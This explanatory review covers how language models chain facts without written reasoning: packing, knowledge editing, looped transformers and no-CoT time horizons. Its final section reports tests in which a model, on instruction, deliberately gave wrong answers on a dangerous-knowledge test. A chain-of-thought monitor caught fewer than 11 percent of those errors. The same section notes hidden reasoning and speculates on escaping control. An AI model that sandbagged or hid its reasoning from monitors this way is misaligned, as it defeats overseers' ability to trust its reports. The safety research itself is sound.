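Developers usually fill each training sequence with several unrelated documents, which is called packing, so facts from different documents can also meet during training. *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, from December 2025, tested whether this matters. The researchers trained small models on Wikipedia articles, packing together articles that the benchmark lists for the same question, some relevant and some distractors. The models then answered questions without seeing the articles. For Gemma 2 2B on HotpotQA, the results were:

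| Articles in each training sequence | Correct answers | Recalled articles with wrong content |
|---|---|---|
| One | 58.6% | 15.5% |
| Two, in new combinations for every pass through the data | 63.7% | 11.1% |
| Two, always together but in changing order | 61.2% | 14.9% |
| Two, always together and in the same order | 57.0% | 32.9% |

The benefit mostly disappeared when the researchers stopped tokens in one article from attending to tokens in the other. Larger packs eventually hurt performance, and with ten articles per pack, nearly half of the recalled articles had wrong content.

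Despite the title, these models wrote out the relevant articles before answering, so the scores measure recall followed by written reasoning. They don't show that packing helps a model combine facts silently. Always presenting the same two documents together also made the model worse at recalling each one, so a tester who trains facts in fixed pairs should check the single-hop questions again before concluding that the model failed to combine the facts.

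### Practice as a second hop

The small model in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (August 2026) could answer new two-hop questions only if their second fact had served as a second hop in training. It was trained on 40,000 single facts, which linked 2,000 symbols through 200 relations, and on 273,600 two-hop questions. These questions used only 95 percent of the facts. We call those facts practiced and the rest unpracticed.

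The table compares a standard eight-layer model with looped models, which use the same layers twice. The last column is for questions in ordinary language built from Wikidata:

| First fact | Second fact | Standard, symbols | Looped, symbols | Looped, language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practiced | Practiced | About 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Unpracticed | Practiced | Over 80% | 97% | 98% |
| Practiced | Unpracticed | Almost 0% | 97% | 79% |
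| Unpracticed | Unpracticed | Almost 0% | 84% | 66% |

The researchers traced the standard model's failures to what its upper layers had learned. When the model answers a single-hop question, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only convert it into an output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge entity, so the upper layers have to look up the second fact. They have learned to do this for practiced facts, but for unpracticed facts they have only learned to convert an answer the lower layers have already found.

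Attention-blocking experiments supported this account. Blocking the last token's access to the head entity in layers 6 to 8 had little effect on accuracy in single-hop questions. In two-hop questions, blocking its access to the bridge entity in those layers reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

The researchers also explain why the model could eventually answer two-hop questions with an unpracticed first fact. They replaced the hidden state for a bridge entity with one from a different fact that had the same answer. Early in training, this usually made the model get the two-hop answer wrong, because its representation of an entity depended on the fact it came from. Later the states became interchangeable, first for practiced facts and then for unpracticed ones, and accuracy rose at the same times.

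They tested two repairs. The first gave the upper layers extra training on the unpracticed facts after normal training, using hidden states as input instead of symbols. Accuracy on questions with unpracticed second facts rose substantially, although this training contained no two-hop questions. The second repair, a looped design, worked better and didn't need the extra training. It processes the question twice through the same layers, so what they learn about looking up a fact from a name is also available on the second pass. The hidden state for the bridge entity also became much more similar to the state for its name, with a cosine similarity of 0.81 in the looped model and about zero in the standard one.

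The size of the gain depends on the set-up. In the paper's main experiment, the looped model was about 60 percent accurate when both facts were unpracticed. Deeper looped models did better than shallow ones. These are small models trained for one task, and the standard one needed 3.5 million training steps. Some frontier models also reuse layers, but this experiment can't show how much that contributes to their scores.

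### Why edited facts don't carry over

Shi (November 2026) describes an edit that teaches a model that gelato comes from Portugal. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model completed "The capital of the country where gelato originated is" with "Rome", which shows it still used the old bridge entity, Italy. In another case, the model learned that the band The Fireballs came from England. When asked for the head of state of the band's country, it answered "England", giving the new bridge entity as the final answer.

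Shi argues that fine-tuning teaches a model to say the new name without giving it the hidden state that the second lookup needs. To locate that lookup, Shi took the hidden state at "Japan" in the neutral sentence "This is about Japan" and inserted it at the end of a bridge description such as "the country of citizenship of [person]". In the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B, inserting it helped most in layers 2 to 10 and hardly at all in late layers. The second lookup kept using the bridge description until about layer 24.

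Shi then measured the distance at layer 24 between the hidden state at the bridge description and the state for the new entity, where zero means identical. The distance rose from 0.70 before the edit to 0.79 after ordinary fine-tuning. Although the fine-tuned model could state the new fact in nearly every case, the state used by the second lookup had moved slightly away from the state for the new entity.

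Patching was used to test whether this mattered, on 213 two-hop questions from MQuAKE in which the edited fact comes first and the model already knows the second. Versions of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned in different ways answered 21 to 28 percent of them correctly in cloze form. Inserting the state for the new entity at the bridge description raised every version to 54 or 55 percent. Inserting the state for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20 percent, so the gain didn't come from disturbing the model.

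The remedy, called LEGIBLE, adds this goal to fine-tuning. Let h be the edited model's hidden state at the end of the bridge description, and e the original model's state for the new entity in the neutral sentence, both at layer 24. The added loss is:

read loss = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

It is zero when the two states are the same. A matching "keep loss" penalizes changes to the states for three other subjects of the same relation, so that making one person a citizen of Japan doesn't do the same to everybody. The complete objective is:

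total loss = ordinary language loss + 3 × (read loss + keep loss)

Shi applied each edit separately and counted an answer as correct if the model got either the cloze or the question form right:

| Model | Own knowledge, before the edit | After ordinary fine-tuning | After LEGIBLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 30% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 30% | 62% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52% | 30% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61% | 38% | 78% |

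The stricter scoring rule described earlier lowers the figures in the first row to 35, 15 and 50 percent, in the same order. On the benchmark with fictional people, LEGIBLE raised Llama 3 8B from 17 to 49 percent.

Extra practice questions were much less effective. CaKE, an editing method that adds reasoning exercises written by another model, scored 27 percent on the 213 questions with Qwen2.5-7B, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning. The target for the hidden state also mattered. LEGIBLE scored only about 22 percent when Shi changed only the target, pulling the hidden state toward the vector that makes the model output the new name. This helps explain why Balesni and colleagues' logit-lens objective had failed, since it also favored hidden states that lead the model to output the name.

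The 71 percent score and the model's own 54 percent are not strictly comparable, because the edit replaces one bridge entity with another, and facts about the new one may be easier to recall. Shi's additional experiment avoids this problem by using LEGIBLE to teach Qwen2.5-7B facts it already knew. On 203 new two-hop questions about the same bridge entities, accuracy rose from 75 to 89 percent, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it to 57 percent. The model gained no new information, so the way it represented the first fact must have caused some of its original failures.

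The repair does little for facts it doesn't rewrite. Rewriting 120 facts of one relation barely changed accuracy on that relation's other facts, at 56 percent compared with 54. LEGIBLE also has side effects. After the edit, Qwen2.5-7B still correctly answered 66 percent of the questions about other subjects of the edited relation that it had answered correctly before. Ordinary fine-tuning preserved 42 percent, while AlphaEdit, which changes early feed-forward blocks directly, preserved 98 percent.

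### Where the explanations agree and conflict

The results are easier to compare when we separate natural facts, which a model learned in pretraining, from synthetic ones, which it learned by fine-tuning or editing. The last three columns give the prediction of each explanation:

| First fact | Second fact | Result | The bridge entity arrives too late | The second fact lacks practice as a second hop | The bridge entity is only a word to say |
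|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Natural | 54% for Qwen2.5-7B | Failure when the first lookup finishes late | Failure for unpracticed second facts | Failure for some first facts |
| Synthetic | Natural | About 20% for fictional people, 30% for edited facts | Failure if fine-tuning stores the first fact in late layers | Mostly success | Mostly failure |
| Natural | Synthetic | 81–89% after fine-tuning, 6–12% after AlphaEdit | Depends on where the model stores the second fact | Failure | Success |
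| Synthetic | Synthetic, learned separately | Chance | Failure unless the facts are in the right layers | Failure | Failure |

In all three explanations, the first lookup can succeed while the second fails, and a model can know a fact well enough to state it without every layer being able to use it. With two natural facts, any of the three explanations could apply, and the model may fail on different questions for different reasons.

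Every explanation predicts that the model will fail to combine two synthetic facts, but the attempted repair helps tell the explanations apart. In the staged training, layers 12 to 24 learned the second facts, so those layers had to do more than convert a finished answer. The model still failed, which is hard to explain by storage order or a lack of lookups in the upper layers. A bridge entity in the wrong form explains the failure more easily, but the training also reduced single-hop accuracy, so this explanation is uncertain.

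When the first fact is synthetic and the second natural, models succeed less often than practice alone would predict. The second facts in these tests, such as a country's capital, have probably served as second hops many times in pretraining. But the small model needed very long training before unpracticed first facts produced an interchangeable hidden state, and brief fine-tuning may never reach that stage. If so, the read loss directly trains the state that the small model developed slowly, and *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* and Shi describe the same requirement. We could test this by training longer on the synthetic first facts, mixed with ordinary text and without the read loss, and checking whether the bridge state and the two-hop score improve together.

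The real conflict is over questions that combine a natural first fact with a synthetic second one. The scores of 81 to 89 percent may overstate the models' success, because the answer to these questions is the name that fine-tuning had just taught the model to say, and some of the questions have two edited facts. Each model had learned only one edit, or a few related ones, and tended to give the new name even where it was wrong. AlphaEdit, which rarely changes other answers, scored 6 to 12 percent when only the second fact was edited. Those low scores are consistent with the model not having practiced using the second fact, and also with the fact being stored in layers that are too early.

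An experiment could decide between the two explanations by teaching a model a different invented fact about each of many real musicians, such as a favorite bridge. The model would then be asked for the favorite bridge of "the performer of Imagine". Repeating one trained name would no longer work, because there would be dozens of possible answers. If practice is essential, accuracy should stay near chance until some of these facts also appear in two-hop training questions, and then rise only for those facts. If the form of the bridge entity (here, the musician) is what matters, the model should do about as well as it does with two natural facts.

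The back-patching results also conflict with the result for one method in Shi's comparison. LRSD trains the head entity's hidden state in a middle layer to resemble the model's own state from a later layer. This is close to a permanent back-patch, but it scored only 23 percent on the 213 questions with Qwen2.5-7B, below ordinary fine-tuning. A later layer's state may be in the wrong form even when it is supplied to an earlier layer. Or LRSD may have done worse because it uses fixed layers, whereas back-patching chose the best pair of layers for each question. Testing a fixed-layer back-patch and Shi's neutral-sentence patch on the same natural failures would distinguish between these explanations.

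### A diagnostic order for a failed question

The cheapest checks come first, because many apparent failures of combination have simpler causes.

1. Ask both single-hop questions again in several wordings, and then the two-hop question with written steps. Also put the bridge entity's name into the two-hop question in place of its description. If the model now fails, the problem is recall, wording or the answer key.
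2. Look at the wrong answer. "Maria" for Mozart's mother's spouse suggests that the bridge entity outcompeted the answer. "Constanze" suggests that the model skipped the first relation. After an edit, an answer that would have been right before it suggests that the model still uses the old bridge entity.
3. Combine each fact with several others. If the performer of "Imagine" causes trouble whatever the question asks about him, suspect the first fact or the form of its bridge entity. If a question about John Lennon's spouse fails however the question describes Lennon, suspect that the second fact lacks practice as a second hop.
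4. Insert the model's own state for the bridge entity, taken from a neutral sentence, at the end of the bridge description in an early or middle layer. Repeat this with an unrelated entity as a control. If only the correct entity produces the right answer, the second lookup works and the fault lies in the bridge.
5. If step 4 succeeds, try a back-patch with layers chosen on other questions. Success suggests that the model had a usable bridge entity but too late. Failure suggests that it never identified the entity or represented it in an unsuitable form, and the read-out methods described earlier can help tell these apart.
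6. If step 4 fails, examine the second fact. For an open model, training the upper layers on that fact from hidden states, without any two-hop questions, would test whether they had never learned the lookup.

A single question can be misleading at any of these steps, so the tester should run the steps on a group of failures and report how many each one repairs. Some failures will probably remain unexplained. When Shi inserted the right state into the unedited Qwen2.5-7B, the model still missed 32 percent of the cloze questions, far more than gaps in its knowledge of the second facts would explain.

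The first three steps also work on a closed model. They can show which fact is associated with the failure, but the tester needs access to hidden states to tell whether the bridge entity appeared late or in the wrong form.

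## Testing longer chains and newer models

Each extra hop gives a model another bridge entity to find in time and in a usable form, so we would expect more failures on longer chains. Greenblatt's dataset can show how quickly success falls, because it has questions of two, three and four hops built from the same kinds of facts. These are scores for immediate answers, using filler or repeated questions where they helped:

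| Model | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% | At or near chance |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% | At or near chance |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% | At or near chance |

Gemini's three-hop score is clearly evidence of reasoning, but GPT-4's is not, because a model could score almost 5 percent by always giving the most common answer. Gemini correctly named the flower of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union equals Alexander Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state is Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod. Gemini missed a question of the same form that started from the atomic number of nickel. That number is 28, the 28th state is Texas, and its flower is the bluebonnet. Greenblatt saw no strong pattern separating the three-hop questions Gemini got right from those it got wrong.

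Gemini's score fell from 60 percent at two hops to 34 percent at three. The same proportional drop would have left about 19 percent at four hops, but the actual score was lower, near chance. The model may run out of layers, or it may struggle with the obscure facts that many of the four-hop questions pass through, such as the day of the month on which an actress was born or the number of counties in a state. Claude Opus 4.5 scored above 95 percent at every chain length when it could reason in writing, so a strong model can recall these facts, though perhaps not easily enough to use them without writing out its reasoning.

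Four-hop scores look much better in a multiple-choice test. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 967 four-hop questions with four options each. GPT-5.4 chose correctly 49 percent of the time when it answered directly and 71 percent with chain of thought. Guessing gives 25 percent, and the options can make some hops unnecessary. One question asks which political party in the home country of the playwright who wrote *Candida* began *n* years before 1968, where *n* is the number of ways to choose three people from seven. The playwright is George Bernard Shaw, the country is Ireland, the number is 35, and the party is Fine Gael, which dates from 1933. All four options are Irish parties, so a model can ignore Shaw and look for the one that began in 1933.

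### Chains and sums

A question can require several facts without chaining them. To add uranium's atomic number to Euler's age at death, a model can recall both numbers at the same time, because neither lookup depends on the other. In a chain, each lookup after the first depends on the previous result.

In Greenblatt's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 got 85.7 percent of two-fact sums right, but only 7.3 percent when the question asked for the element whose atomic number equals the sum. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 89 to 36 percent. Naming an element from its number is easy as a separate question, so the drop must come largely from having to do this lookup after the addition. The harder set also has no atomic numbers among the facts to add, but this probably explains little of the drop, because scores on the easier set varied little with the type of fact.

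Wrong totals can also show partial success. When Gemini had six facts to add, it came within 10 of the right total 75 percent of the time, even though the median total was 288. Its totals tended to be too low, perhaps because it sometimes skipped a number. A near miss is less useful in the middle of a chain, where the next step may be to name the element with that number, because element 85 has a completely different name from element 86.

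Adding more facts still made the sums harder. Greenblatt had expected models to get about half of the five-fact sums right, but they got fewer. Recalling facts in parallel means that no lookup has to wait for another, but the model still has to find every number and keep them separate.

### A forecast from 2023

In January 2023 the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that future language models would continue to struggle to combine facts without chain of thought. Gao posted two questions based on this prediction on Manifold, a prediction market site, with a deadline at the end of 2025. For the first, a model had to add uranium's atomic number to Euler's age at death (92 + 76 = 168). For the second, which was harder, it had to add the number of faces on a cube to Euler's age at death and name the element with that atomic number, which is lead.

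By January 2026 the prediction had failed on the easier question. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered it correctly in all 128 attempts. They may have been trained on online copies of the question, but they also scored 85.1 and 91.5 percent, respectively, on new questions that required adding an atomic number and an age.

The result for the harder question is less clear. Gemini answered it correctly 80 percent of the time with filler, while Opus 4.5 failed every time. Gao's rules called for temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable next token, but at that setting Gemini kept writing out its reasoning, which invalidated the test. Greenblatt raised the temperature slightly, discarded the attempts with reasoning, and got eight right answers out of eight. Greenblatt concluded that both questions should resolve as "yes", though the worked examples in the prompt probably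 went beyond what Gao intended. In September 2026 Subramani found one of Gao's markets still open, with traders putting the chance of "yes" at 68 percent.

### From Einstein to an element

Subramani's own test compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, on 24 new prompts. One of them asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor gave his name to an airport, the airport serves a capital, the capital lies on a river, and the river flows through Einstein's city of birth. The steps are:

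1. Albert Einstein was born in Ulm.
2. The longest river through Ulm is the Danube.
3. The national capital farthest down the Danube is Belgrade.
4. Belgrade's international airport bears the name of Nikola Tesla.
5. "Tesla" has five letters.
6. Element 5 is boron.

Subramani then shortened the chain from the beginning, by naming Ulm, the Danube or Belgrade in the question. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the number of attempts:

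| Named in the question | Steps left | Astra | Plausible range for Astra | Sol | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein | 6 | 20% | 8–42% | 0% | 20 |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 48–74% | 4% | 50 |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 56–81% | 0% | 50 |
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 84–100% | 30% | 20 |

Naming Ulm instead of Einstein roughly tripled Astra's score, but naming the Danube instead of Ulm made no clear difference. Einstein's birthplace is well known, so Astra probably failed because the chain was too long rather than because it didn't know the fact. The shorter versions support this, since Astra could handle everything after Ulm more often than not.

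However, a model might reach the answer without following the whole chain. Few inventors have an international airport named after them, and Tesla is among the most famous of those who do, so a model might get from "inventor" and "airport" to Tesla without using the river. A model could also skip everything before the last step and guess. Most surnames have four to nine letters, so it could choose among six elements and be right about 17 percent of the time. Astra's 20 percent on the longest version is no better than that. A tester could check for both shortcuts by deleting the clause about the capital, as in the ablated prompts used to filter two-hop questions. If Astra still answered "boron", its scores on the longer versions would be much weaker evidence that it had followed the chain.

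Another of Subramani's questions asks for the best-known physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used to make sake. The grain is rice, so the answer is Richard Feynman. Astra answered correctly every time, and Sol never did. Astra was still right every time when the question described sake as the national drink of the country whose flag is a red disc on white, so adding steps doesn't always lower Astra's score. Both models failed every time on a puzzle that required decoding a message from one example.

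Based on the whole set, Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when at least one fact is fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. These limits depend on what counts as a hop, because counting the letters in "Tesla" is a step but not a recalled fact. Subramani warns that the hop labels in the charts may be one too low.

### Why 540 replies are not 540 questions

Subramani's 540 replies per model come from 20 attempts at most prompts and 50 at two of them. Repeating a question gives a precise score for that question but little information about others, because the model has the same knowledge and gaps every time.

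Gemini scored 80 percent on Gao's harder question but only 36 percent on different questions with the same form. A thousand more attempts at Gao's question would have made the 80 percent figure more precise without revealing this gap. The question was unusually easy for its form, perhaps because six is a small number to add.

The uncertainty in an average over Q questions, each asked n times, has two parts:

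(standard error)² = (variance between questions) / Q + (average variance within a question) / (Q × n)

Repeating each question reduces only the last term. Suppose a model always answers 12 of 24 questions correctly and always misses the other 12. Its score is 50 percent, with a margin of error of about 20 points no matter how many times the tester repeats the questions. Treating 540 replies as separate questions would put the margin at about 4 points.

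Even 24 overstates the number of independent prompts, because some are versions of each other. Four of the seven that Subramani singles out are parts of the Einstein chain, so one unusual fact about Belgrade's airport would affect all four. A better test of chain length would use many separate chains and shorten each one in the same way. Still, Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt, and the large gaps on several unrelated questions make it unlikely that Astra was ahead only by luck.

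### Using the same layers more than once

Subramani suspects that Astra's architecture helps it with long chains. In September, Fortune (2026) covered a report by The Information that OpenAI had used looped transformers in Astra. A looped transformer runs the same stack of layers more than once before it produces a token. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a post written just after the news broke, compares a 32-layer model that loops twice with an ordinary 64-layer model. Both run 64 layers in sequence, but the looped model has only 32 layers of parameters.

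Looping could help when the model identifies the bridge entity only after passing the layer that stores the next fact. On the next pass, the model reaches that layer again with the bridge entity available. Subramani adds that the model can carry much more information from one pass to the next than a single written token could hold.

A simplified calculation shows how large this effect could be. Assume that a model stores each fact in one layer, chosen at random, and can use a fact only after it has found the previous one. It can finish a chain in one pass only if all the facts happen to lie in the right order. These are the chances that it finishes in time:

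| Hops | One pass | Two passes | Three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 17% | 83% | 100% |
| 4 | 4% | 50% | 96% |
| 5 | 1% | 23% | 78% |

Under these assumptions, an ordinary model with twice as many layers would gain nothing, because its facts would be no more likely to be stored in the right order. Real models often store facts in several places and recall more than one at a time, so the percentages don't predict actual scores. But they show why two models with the same depth could perform very differently on chains of facts.

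OpenAI has published little about how Astra loops. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", and guesses from this that Astra makes three or four passes. The post also includes a literature summary, written by a Claude model, in which published models range from two passes in the largest to 64 in a much smaller one. The technology writer Sebastian Raschka calls looping a tiny change and argues that it doesn't necessarily hide a model's reasoning.

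### Evidence from small looped models

In November 2026, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues tested whether looped models look up stored facts one after another (*When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*). One of their models runs its four layers six times. It had learned invented facts in training, and each question gave it only a starting entity and a list of relations.

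Using probes, the researchers found the bridge entities in the hidden states in the order of the chain. In ten-hop questions, they then replaced the part of a hidden state that represented the current bridge entity with the corresponding part from another question. The other question started from a different entity but had the same relations left to follow. The model gave the answer that followed from the inserted entity in 79 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the pass in which they made the change.

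Two controls support the conclusion that the model used the bridge entity. From the second pass on, replacing a random part of the same size in the hidden state produced that answer 68 to 82 percentage points less often. When the researchers inserted a state for the same entity reached through different relations, the model kept its original answer more than 99 percent of the time. The state therefore worked as input for the next lookup regardless of how the model had reached it.

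The model could complete more than one hop per pass. It reached 80 percent accuracy on six-hop chains after four passes and on twelve-hop chains after six passes. The two extra passes added eight layer operations.

The same study compared looped and ordinary models on single facts about invented people. Looping didn't let a model store more, but it made the facts readable earlier. A looped model reached half of its final readability after 23 to 65 percent of its total depth, compared with 81 to 88 percent for an ordinary model with equally wide layers and the same depth. Earlier retrieval would leave more of the model's depth for a second lookup, though the study didn't test this by comparing the two designs on chains. The timing also depended on training, since nearly all the information was readable after the first pass when the researchers trained the looped models to answer after every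 pass.

Ordinary models can also learn long chains, but they need more layers and far more training data. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* reports on small models trained from scratch on chains of two, three and four hops. The layers they needed grew in proportion to the number of hops, while the training data they needed grew exponentially. If each extra hop multiplied the data by ten, for example, a model that needed 10,000 examples for two hops would need a million for four. A curriculum, which orders the training examples by difficulty, reduced the data needed but didn't remove the problem.

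These results make it unlikely that depth alone explains Astra's scores. If the number of hops grows in proportion to depth, a model at most twice as deep as GPT-4 should manage at most about twice as many hops. GPT-4 was only slightly better than guessing on two-hop questions, whereas Astra answered much longer ones. Looping might let Astra use its depth more effectively, and it might also reduce the need for training data, because the model can reuse a lookup learned for one hop in the next. The results from the small looped models described earlier support this idea, since those models could use facts they had never practiced as a second hop.

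All of this is still a hypothesis about Astra. The experiments used small models and invented facts, and Massoli and colleagues say their results may not extend to models trained on natural text. Astra also differs from Sol in other ways, such as its training data. The clearest test would be to run the same model with different numbers of passes and see whether each additional pass lets it complete longer chains. Only OpenAI can do this with Astra, but other researchers could try it on open looped models.

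### Measuring how long a task a model can do without writing

Recalling a chain of facts is only one kind of unwritten reasoning. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measured a wider range with 43 benchmarks that include mathematics, programming and questions about deception. For each question they estimated how long a person would need. Some of these times came from human trials, and a Claude model estimated others. They then fitted a curve to each model's results:

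chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + a log t))

Here t is the human time, and a and b are fitted to the data; a is negative because longer tasks are harder. The model's time horizon is the value of t at which its chance of success is 50 percent. GPT-5.5's time horizon was about three minutes, and across models released since 2019 the time horizon had doubled about once a year.

Astra's horizon appears to be much longer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute measured 30.9 minutes on competition mathematics, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI gives no time horizon of its own, but it found that Astra could do many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could. At one doubling a year, going from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes would have taken about three years.

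The broader set of benchmarks gives a similar but much less certain result. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the horizon between eight minutes and an hour, and probably at 15 to 40 minutes. Astra scored at least 98 percent on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, so the set contained too few hard tasks to show where its success rate would fall to half. The fitted curve gave 150 minutes, with no upper limit on the plausible range. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. One commenter objected that Astra might well succeed on some real tasks of two to four hours, and would conclude only that the horizon was above eight minutes. Even eight minutes would exceed the team's earlier forecast of seven minutes by 2028.

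A single horizon also doesn't show how much performance differs between tasks. Astra's horizon ranged from 15 seconds for a type of number puzzle to 2.6 hours for judging whether another AI system's actions were suspicious, among the individual benchmarks where the researchers could estimate one. Its accuracy on sudoku was only 31 percent, compared with 25 percent for GPT-5.5.

Astra also does worse on fact chains than its overall time horizon suggests. It often misses chains that Subramani thinks a person who knew all the facts could answer in under two minutes. A mathematics problem that takes a person half an hour may involve many calculations that a model can do in parallel, or a pattern that it recognizes at once. A fact chain has fewer steps, but most of them depend on the one before. The time horizon covers varied work done without written reasoning, so fact chains are a more direct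 measure of how many dependent lookups a model can do.

Each kind of test can also be used to check the other's results. Subramani at first suspected that Astra had a long horizon because it had seen the problems in training. Astra's success on newly written chains made that explanation less likely, although it doesn't show that the 30-minute figure is right.

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published comparable fact-chain scores for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Subramani suspects it is hard to stop Claude models from reasoning, which may make them difficult to include in such a comparison.

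### What a monitor can miss

A model that can follow a four-step chain without writing may have taken those steps even if they don't appear in its chain of thought. When OpenAI told Astra not to reason about a question concerning an official's nickname and to think of anything else, Astra wrote about sunlight on a desk and a mug by the window, then named the right official.

OpenAI's tests suggest that written reasoning is still informative when a task is too long for the model to do silently. In one test, Astra had to solve a mathematics problem secretly while doing programming work. The researchers chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Whenever it solved one, a monitor that could read both its reasoning and its actions detected what it was doing.

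Short decisions are much easier to hide. OpenAI instructed both models to give wrong answers on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor reading the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11 percent of Astra's. Watching the model's actions helps little here, because a deliberate wrong answer looks the same as an honest mistake. It works better when the action itself is suspicious. For example, in another test, Astra carried out some attacks on a decoy system without writing any reasoning, and a monitor that could see its actions caught all of them.

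How much unwritten reasoning is dangerous therefore depends on what the model would use it for. Ward and colleagues think three minutes' worth might be enough to decide whether to follow an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not to make complex long-term plans to gain power. Subramani guesses that simple deliberate underperformance takes zero to three hops, while escaping human control would take many more. Nobody has measured those numbers, and testing models on questions like the one about Belgrade's airport wouldn't measure them. But if underperformance does take only zero to three hops, Astra can already do enough unwritten reasoning to underperform on purpose, and checking its written reasoning wouldn't be enough to rule that out.
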